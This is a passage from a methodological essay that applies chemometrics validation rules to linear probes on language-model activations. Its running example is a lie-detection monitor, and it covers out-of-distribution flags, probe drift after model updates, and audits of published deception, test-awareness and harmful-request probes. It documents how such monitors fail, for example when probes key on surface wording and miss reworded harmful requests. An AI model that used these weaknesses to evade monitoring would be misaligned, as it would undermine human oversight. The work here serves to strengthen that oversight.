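Suppose the nine numbers are uncorrelated and each has variance 1 on normal text. The mean squared distance of normal text from its own centre is then 9. If the centre of the hate speech is a distance of 1 from the normal centre, but each of its variances is only 0.8, its mean squared distance from the normal centre is $1+9\times0.8=8.2$. On average, the hate speech is closer to the normal centre than normal text is, even though its own centre is elsewhere.

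Text length can make a distance score seem more effective than it is. One score, different from $T^2$ and $Q$, detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. Before relying on $T^2$ or $Q$, the lie-probe team should test whether they distinguish inputs known to be unfamiliar, such as long role-plays, from ordinary conversations of similar length.

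A high $Q$ may also be more serious for the lie probe than for a PLS calibration. A PLS calibration leaves the remainder $e$ out of its predictions, as it did for the contaminated sample. A logistic regression probe fitted to all 4,096 activations adds $w^\top e$ to its score, so an unfamiliar pattern can change the score. The team can compute this term for each flagged sentence to see how much of the score comes from outside the components.

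### Probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on two language models and applied them unchanged after up to 12 kinds of update. Using six layers and five training subsets for each probe gave 2,520 comparisons. The updates included quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits; LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

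| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes losing 0.05 or more | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The property a probe detected affected its loss of accuracy as much as the kind of update did. Over all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. AUROC also understated the damage to monitors that need a low false-alarm rate. Probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of positives they caught fell by 11.7 percentage points.

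*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a more encouraging result for much heavier updates. It tests probes for unsafe requests from four base models on chat models and on reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the change in AUROC was only −0.011 to +0.027. The prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the most stable of the four properties. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their main results suggest, and neither supports a general rule that probes keep working after fine-tuning.

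The thresholds were less stable than the AUROC. On a second collection of prompts, the base-model probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38–68% when applied to the reasoning models. A slope and bias correction, or a new threshold, can repair such a shift if the scores still rank the prompts well.

If the order has changed, a team can use direct standardization. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map $A$ that converts the new activations $h'$ into approximations of the old ones, $h\approx Ah'$. The original probe could then use $Ah'$. Of 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient criterion, but the personal-information probes recovered almost completely,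 scoring between 0.853 and 0.861 compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts failed, as expected. Leask and Al Moubayed also attribute some poor transfer between base and fine-tuned models to simple transformations of the activations.

For a linear probe, this repair is simpler than it looks. The score after conversion is

$$w^\top Ah'+b=(A^\top w)^\top h'+b,$$

so only the 4,096 numbers in $A^\top w$ matter, not the nearly 17 million in $A$. If the team fits $A$ by ridge regression, these are exactly the weights that it would get by ridge regression of the old probe's scores on the new activations. Realignment therefore amounts to training a new probe with the old probe's scores as labels. It can restore what the old probe did, but if that probe detected the instruction instead of the lie, the new one will too. Mark and Workman's warning about reference values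 from another instrument applies here.

Piecewise standardization doesn't carry over to neural networks, because neurons have no meaningful neighbours. But shared samples are much easier to obtain than in chemometrics, where butter spoils and tablets get lost. A team that keeps the old version of a model can run a saved text through both versions at any time.

Shared texts can even help move a probe between unrelated models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each input by the angles between its activations and the activations of several hundred fixed texts, called anchors. The list of angles has the same length for every model, so they could train a probe on one model and apply it to another without new labels. The transferred probes predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem with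 a mean AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on each target model.

The transferred mathematics probe, however, scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. A team without labels from the new model would not have noticed the failure. Bakker and Louizos also found that probes on anchor angles lost less performance than ordinary probes after fine-tuning of the model.

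### The lie probe after an update

If the lie-probe team's model is updated after the probe has passed its external test, the team should rerun all the external conversations from the earlier example (30 deceptive, 30 honest but deliberately difficult, and 300 ordinary) in two ways.

First, it runs the saved texts unchanged through the new version. The statements' labels also stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the activations. Before the update, the probe caught 24 of the 30 deceptive conversations. Suppose it now catches 18, having lost six and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability that the six changes would be all losses or all gains would be $2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 3%. Treating the two results as coming from different conversations would give a probability of about 8%, so reusing the same texts makes the comparison more sensitive.

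Then the team gives the new version the same prompts and lets it write its own answers, because the probe will be used on answers like these rather than the old model's. The new version may refuse to lie, or lie differently, so someone has to label its answers without seeing the probe's scores.

The team should decide before the rerun which results call for action. It could use the following rules:

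| Result on the new version | Action |
|---|---|
| Almost the same conversations raise alarms, and the probe also does well on the new answers | Keep the probe |
| The AUROC holds, but eight or more of the 300 ordinary conversations raise alarms | Set a new threshold on other honest conversations |
| At least six more deceptive conversations go undetected and none are gained, or the AUROC falls by 0.05 | Realign the probe with other, unlabelled texts and test it again |
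| The realigned probe still fails, or the probe works on the saved texts but not on the new answers | Retrain with other, labelled conversations from the new version |
| A retrained probe fails too | Choose the layer and position again and repeat the whole validation |

The limit is eight alarms because, if the false-alarm rate were still 1%, chance would produce eight or more in 300 conversations only about 1% of the time. The AUROC limit of 0.05 is Duan's criterion for a large loss, but a monitor that must work at a low false-alarm rate may need a stricter limit.

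Between updates, the users' topics and the system prompt can still change. Tracking the share of conversations beyond the $T^2$ or $Q$ limit takes little effort and can warn the team of such changes. If the share rises from 5% to 15%, the team should label some of the flagged conversations and check the probe on them. It should not count a flagged conversation as honest just because the probe gave it a low score.

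The team should also label some of the probe's alarms every month to see how many are correct. It can't measure missed deceptive conversations the same way because they are too rare. If one conversation in 100 is deceptive and the probe catches 80% of those, a sample of 100 conversations without alarms has only about an 18% chance of including a missed one. To measure misses, the team should regularly run known deceptive conversations through the monitor and add new kinds as it discovers them.

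## Which safeguards published probing studies report

Probing researchers use some of the safeguards that chemists recommend far more often than others. Eight studies from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture. They were chosen because each trains probes on language model activations and describes its methods publicly, and because together they cover linguistic structure, deception, reasoning and monitoring. The sample is small and not random. Six of the eight set out to challenge a popular claim or method, so they probably control for confounders more often than most.

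*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) looks for a difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models, and Agarwal and colleagues look for syntax trees. Sahoo and colleagues study types of reasoning, Kumar studies deception in Gemma 3, and Devbunova studies whether models represent that someone is testing them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines probes that detect harmful requests, as do Kramár and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues compare kinds of probe on 113 tasks.

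| Safeguard | Li and Kim | Agarwal and colleagues | Sahoo and colleagues | Kumar | Devbunova | Wang and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits by group | Partly | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Selection kept away from test data | Reported | Partly | Not found | Reported | Not found | Reported | Partly | Partly |
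| Chance or random-network null | Reported | Partly | Reported | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Controls for confounders | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Partly | Partly |
| Text-only or simple baseline | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | Not found | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| External test set | Reported | Reported | Not found | Reported | Partly | Reported | Reported | Reported |
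| Flags for unfamiliar inputs | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Intervention check | Not found | Not found | Reported | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Uncertainty intervals | Partly | Partly | Reported | Reported | Not found | Not found | Reported | Reported |

"Partly" means the safeguard covers only some of the analyses or takes a weaker form. "Not found" means the main description of the methods does not mention the safeguard, though the researchers may have used it and described it in an appendix or only in their code. "External" here means data from another source, which is less than the FDA asks of chemists.

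### Confounders and outside data

Controls for confounders and tests on outside data are the most common safeguards in the table. As a control, Li and Kim also trained probes on the token just before a grammatical error. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong before "likes", so a probe for grammaticality should do no better there than one trained on shuffled labels. The differences between the two ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 percentage points, so Li and Kim counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled-label probe by at least 5 points.

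Agarwal and colleagues tested their control probe, which is supposed to ignore syntax and recover only how similar words are in meaning. They put each of 500 words into ten different sentences and confirmed that the probe's output for a word hardly changed between them. Devbunova matched prompt lengths and also removed telltale leftovers such as "Answer:" from the rewritten prompts.

Such controls can change which probe looks best. On Gemma 3 27B, von Klinski and colleagues compared their own lie-detection probe with an older one. On the ordinary test, where the model wrote its own answers, the older probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.982 against 0.945. When true and false answers shared a prompt, the older probe fell to 0.201 and the new one only to 0.900.

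Testing on outside data made an equally large difference in *False Sense of Security*. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful questions from harmless instructions, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. But a probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained with one collection of harmful questions, flagged none of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

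Their other experiments suggest why. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on the original collections. The researchers also had a language model replace the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After the language model reworded the requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are phrased, though rewording may also have made the prompts resemble the harmless training data in other ways.

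### Weak versions of good safeguards

A study can report a safeguard that gives little protection. Sahoo and colleagues trained a baseline that uses only the number of answer options, and report an accuracy of 33.3%, which is chance level for three classes. But all the abduction questions have two options and all the others have four. A classifier that answers "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four is right two-thirds of the time. The baseline must have been fitted or scored wrongly, so its low accuracy doesn't show how well the option count predicts the class.

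Kumar reports a text-only baseline below 0.5 for the 12B model. The prompts in that data set instruct the model to answer either honestly or falsely, and a classifier based on word counts should separate the two classes almost perfectly if given those instructions. The baseline therefore presumably used only part of the text, and a probe that beats it may still be detecting the instruction.

Li and Kim repeat every analysis 100 times with different random subsets of the sentences, and use a *t*-test to compare the accuracies with those of shuffled-label probes. The test assumes that the runs are independent, but they draw on the same sentences. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a lead of about 0.3 points is significant with 100 runs of each kind, and a lead of about 0.03 points is significant with 10,000, even if no new sentences are added. The 5-point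 minimum is the more meaningful part of their criterion.

Perfect scores are also a problem for bootstrap intervals, which then have no width because every resample is perfect too. Sahoo and colleagues had no errors on 750 independent questions, which gives an exact 95% interval from 99.5% to 100%. That interval is narrow, but with 20 questions it would start at 83%.

### Which gaps matter

None of the eight studies fully reports splitting by group, although several other recent studies do. How a leak between training and test data affects the score depends on the labels. Li and Kim draw sentences at random from data sets built of pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". If one sentence is in the training data and its partner is in the test data, a probe that recognises the partner will give the wrong answer, because the two have opposite labels. The leak should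 therefore lower the score if it has any effect. Their tests on entirely different grammatical phenomena avoid this leak.

In Devbunova's data, a user request and its rewritten version have the same label. The probe trained on all four groups was tested on a random 20% of the prompts, so the same request may have appeared in one format in training and in the other in testing. This could have made the probe look more successful than it was.

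Two of the studies did not fully separate choosing a layer from testing the probe, but this did little harm. Sahoo and colleagues picked the best of 41 layers using the same cross-validated accuracy they report. With 750 questions and three classes, this could raise a useless probe's score from 33% to about 37%, but not to 100%. Agarwal and colleagues picked layers by test scores on one collection of sentences but drew their main conclusions from another, BLiMP, so the choice of layer did not inflate the probes' BLiMP scores.

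The lack of an external test set is more serious in Sahoo and colleagues' study, because each type of reasoning in their data comes from a single benchmark. They mention other benchmarks, FOLIO for deduction and AbductionRules for abduction. Testing the finished probe on those would have shown more directly whether it detects the type of reasoning or the benchmark an example came from.

None of the eight studies reports results for an untrained network with random weights, which is the most important gap for a claim about what a model has learned. Li and Kim's shuffled labels show that activations predict grammaticality, but not that training made them do so. Their claim is plausible, because transfer between grammatical phenomena would be surprising in an untrained network, but testing it would take little compute. Agarwal and colleagues partly address the gap by subtracting each word's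 initial vector from its later activations, which removes some of the information that comes from the word alone.

The comparison of harmful-request probes doesn't report an AUROC for each pair of new collections, which would show how well the probes rank harmful requests above harmless ones. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. The Gemma 3 27B probe flagged no HarmBench requests but flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in another new collection. Those flagged prompts scored higher than every HarmBench request, so the AUROC for the two collections can't be above 0.90, but it could be anywhere below that. A new threshold would restore much of the probe's usefulness if the AUROC were 0.90, but none of it if the AUROC were 0.50.

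To justify a monitor, Kramár and colleagues need realistic estimates of its error rate rather than a permutation test or an intervention, and their design is strong in this respect. Of their nine test sets, four, including long prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), have no counterpart in the training or validation data. Only two have a counterpart in the validation data.

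They also come closest to flagging unfamiliar inputs. Their cascade treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below one threshold and harmful if its score is above a second, higher threshold. A language model judges the prompts in between. A version that consults the language model for about 8% of prompts makes fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. But an unfamiliar input can still get a confident score. The HarmBench requests that Wang and colleagues' probes missed may well have scored as confidently harmless, and a cascade would then let them through. Chemists would also check how far an input is from the training data.

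### Doing several checks at once

The work these safeguards require does not explain why studies omit them. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene or stay silent, and it reports four checks together. It compares the probes with a classifier of word frequencies, runs them on shuffled labels, evaluates them within families of examples, and chooses the layer using only the training data. The shuffled scores come from only five random seeds, which is enough to reveal a large leak but can't give a $p$-value below 1/6.

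*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) faces a harder problem because it has 8,192 activations and only 100 examples. It chooses the penalty strength by nested cross-validation and repeats the whole procedure on 200 sets of shuffled labels for each layer. The smallest possible $p$ is therefore 1/201, or just under 0.005. If a team tests more than ten layers this way and divides the 5% level by the number of layers, no result can be significant. Using the best score across layers from each shuffle as the comparison avoids this problem without extra computation.

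*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tests probes that predict, before a model answers, whether the answer will be wrong. Probes trained on one source did worse on others, with the AUROC falling from 0.624 to 0.558 for medical questions and from 0.759 to 0.709 for a collection of reading tasks. Training on several sources and keeping only 250 selected activations improved the results. To check whether the selection mattered, the study also tested random sets of 250. These gave much of the same benefit, so most of the gain came from using a smaller probe rather than from finding the right activations. Three of the medical test sets contained only eight to ten wrong answers, so their results are very uncertain.

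### Audits of published probes

Other researchers can sometimes add a missing safeguard after a study is published. *PRISM* (2026) reanalyses a 2025 probe by Abdelnabi and Salem that detects whether a model's written reasoning shows awareness of being tested. The probe was 95.1% accurate. A classifier that used only word counts from the same sentences reached 96.5%, and its strongest features were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model represents test awareness beyond the words in those sentences.

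The audit also found two leaks in the released code for splitting the data. Of 685 positive test examples, 194 also appeared word for word in the training data. Each prompt had a real and a hypothetical version, and 676 of the 1,370 test examples had the other version of their prompt in the training data. Removing the duplicates and keeping both versions of each prompt in the same split lowered the word counter's accuracy only to 96.0%, so the leaks don't explain its success. Abdelnabi and Salem's main claim, that adding the probe's direction changes how the model behaves, needs separate evidence. *PRISM* recommends comparing that effect with the effect of matched control directions.

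Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies a text-only baseline to four influential studies. These studies report that language models encode where places are, how the pieces stand in a game of Othello, whether statements are true, and demographic facts about the user. Some of the claims hold up, while the text alone largely explains others. Garg calls such a baseline a floor and adds a ceiling, the best score that anyone could achieve from all the information the model receives. The useful quantity is then

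$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Garg tested this on small networks trained to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the network has to infer from the results. A probe for the total weight had an $R^2$ of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with relatively more sampling error. The $R^2$ fell because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the probe or the representation failed. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ was 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the new data.

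However, the error of the networks' own estimates rose from within 3% of the theoretical optimum on familiar data to more than twice the optimum on the new data. The probe could still recover the same share of the available information, but the networks no longer used it well. Nobody can compute a ceiling for the lie probe, because nobody knows how well the text and the model's behaviour determine whether a statement is a lie. The floor is easier to estimate, and a team should report it for every data set because it can differ between them.

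### Tools that chemists lack

Probing has some checks that chemometrics lacks or seldom uses. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. A chemist could do the same by assigning each apple an arbitrary value and splitting its scans between training and test data, but chemists more often shuffle labels or replace the inputs with random numbers. Chemometrics has no real counterpart to probing a network with random weights or editing a direction in the activations, although a chemist can add a known amount of glucose to a sample, much as Wang and colleagues edited their prompts.

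Braun asks for two controls wherever a probe compares two sets of texts: one with random labels, and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) observes that a newer line of research on probe directions has not adopted the standard set by control tasks. It therefore adds two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions, and measures the real score in units of each control's spread. The controls had similar average scores but their spreads differed more, so the same result could look more unusual against one than against the other. For example, a difference of 5 points is impressive if random directions vary by 1 point but unremarkable if they vary by 10.

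Only one intervention appears in the table, and it shows why interventions need a control. Sahoo and colleagues steered the model along the difference between its average activations for two types of reasoning, and also along 20 random directions. Steering along the difference corrected 40% of the wrong answers, but the reported $p$-value of 0.286 means that five of the random directions did at least as well. Without that comparison, the 40% might have been taken as evidence that the model uses the direction.

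*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a truth probe detects with what affects the model's answer. It breaks the activations of Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder and ranks them twice, once by how closely they align with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's output responds to them. The two top-200 lists share 22 features, nine times as many as expected by chance, so the rankings are related. But 89% of the features most aligned with the probe are not among those that most affect the output. Seven of the eight studies in the table report no intervention. This is acceptable for Li and Kim's claim about what the model encodes, as long as it isn't read as a claim about what the model uses.

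### Do chemists follow their own rules?

Chemists break these rules too. Westerhuis and colleagues found in 2008 that researchers in metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in living things, almost ignored double cross-validation. In 2025, Camacho was still complaining about researchers who select variables on the full data set. In his demonstration with 20 samples and 1,000 random variables, this mistake gave a fairly good $Q^2$ even in double cross-validation.

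Complaints about such errors are more common than counts of them, and Camacho gives no count. The best-known count comes from the neighbouring field of gene expression, where Dupuy and Simon reviewed 42 cancer studies published in 2004. Half had at least one of three basic statistical flaws, one of which was incorrect cross-validation. This figure covers one field more than 20 years ago and isn't an estimate of how often chemists make the same mistake today. It does show that an error can remain common after a clear warning, since Ambroise and McLachlan had published one in 2002.

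Camacho applies his rules to a PLS-DA validation scheme from Szymańska and colleagues that combines double cross-validation with permutation tests. The scheme keeps every modelling choice away from the test data and provides a proper chance baseline. But all its samples come from one round of data collection, so it can't reveal effects of the laboratory or the instrument. Its error measures also treat false alarms and misses alike. By contrast, most of the eight probing studies test on outside data, but few report a full chance null or keep every choice away from the test data. The difference probably arises because another benchmark takes minutes to download, while another laboratory's samples can take months to collect.

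Anyone can repeat the demonstrations that support the rules, such as fitting PLS-DA to random numbers or moving gene selection inside the folds. The rules therefore don't depend on chemists' authority, and the objection is not decisive. Published chemometric results that ignore the rules deserve as much suspicion as probing results that ignore them.

The objection does suggest that publishing rules is not enough. Stone described double cross-validation in 1974, and researchers were still neglecting it decades later. Checks that run by default are more likely to be used. Software for training probes could automatically repeat the complete analysis on random data, as Camacho recommends, and print the result next to the real score. The lie-probe team can also publish its texts, activations and data-splitting code so that others can run the checks it forgot.
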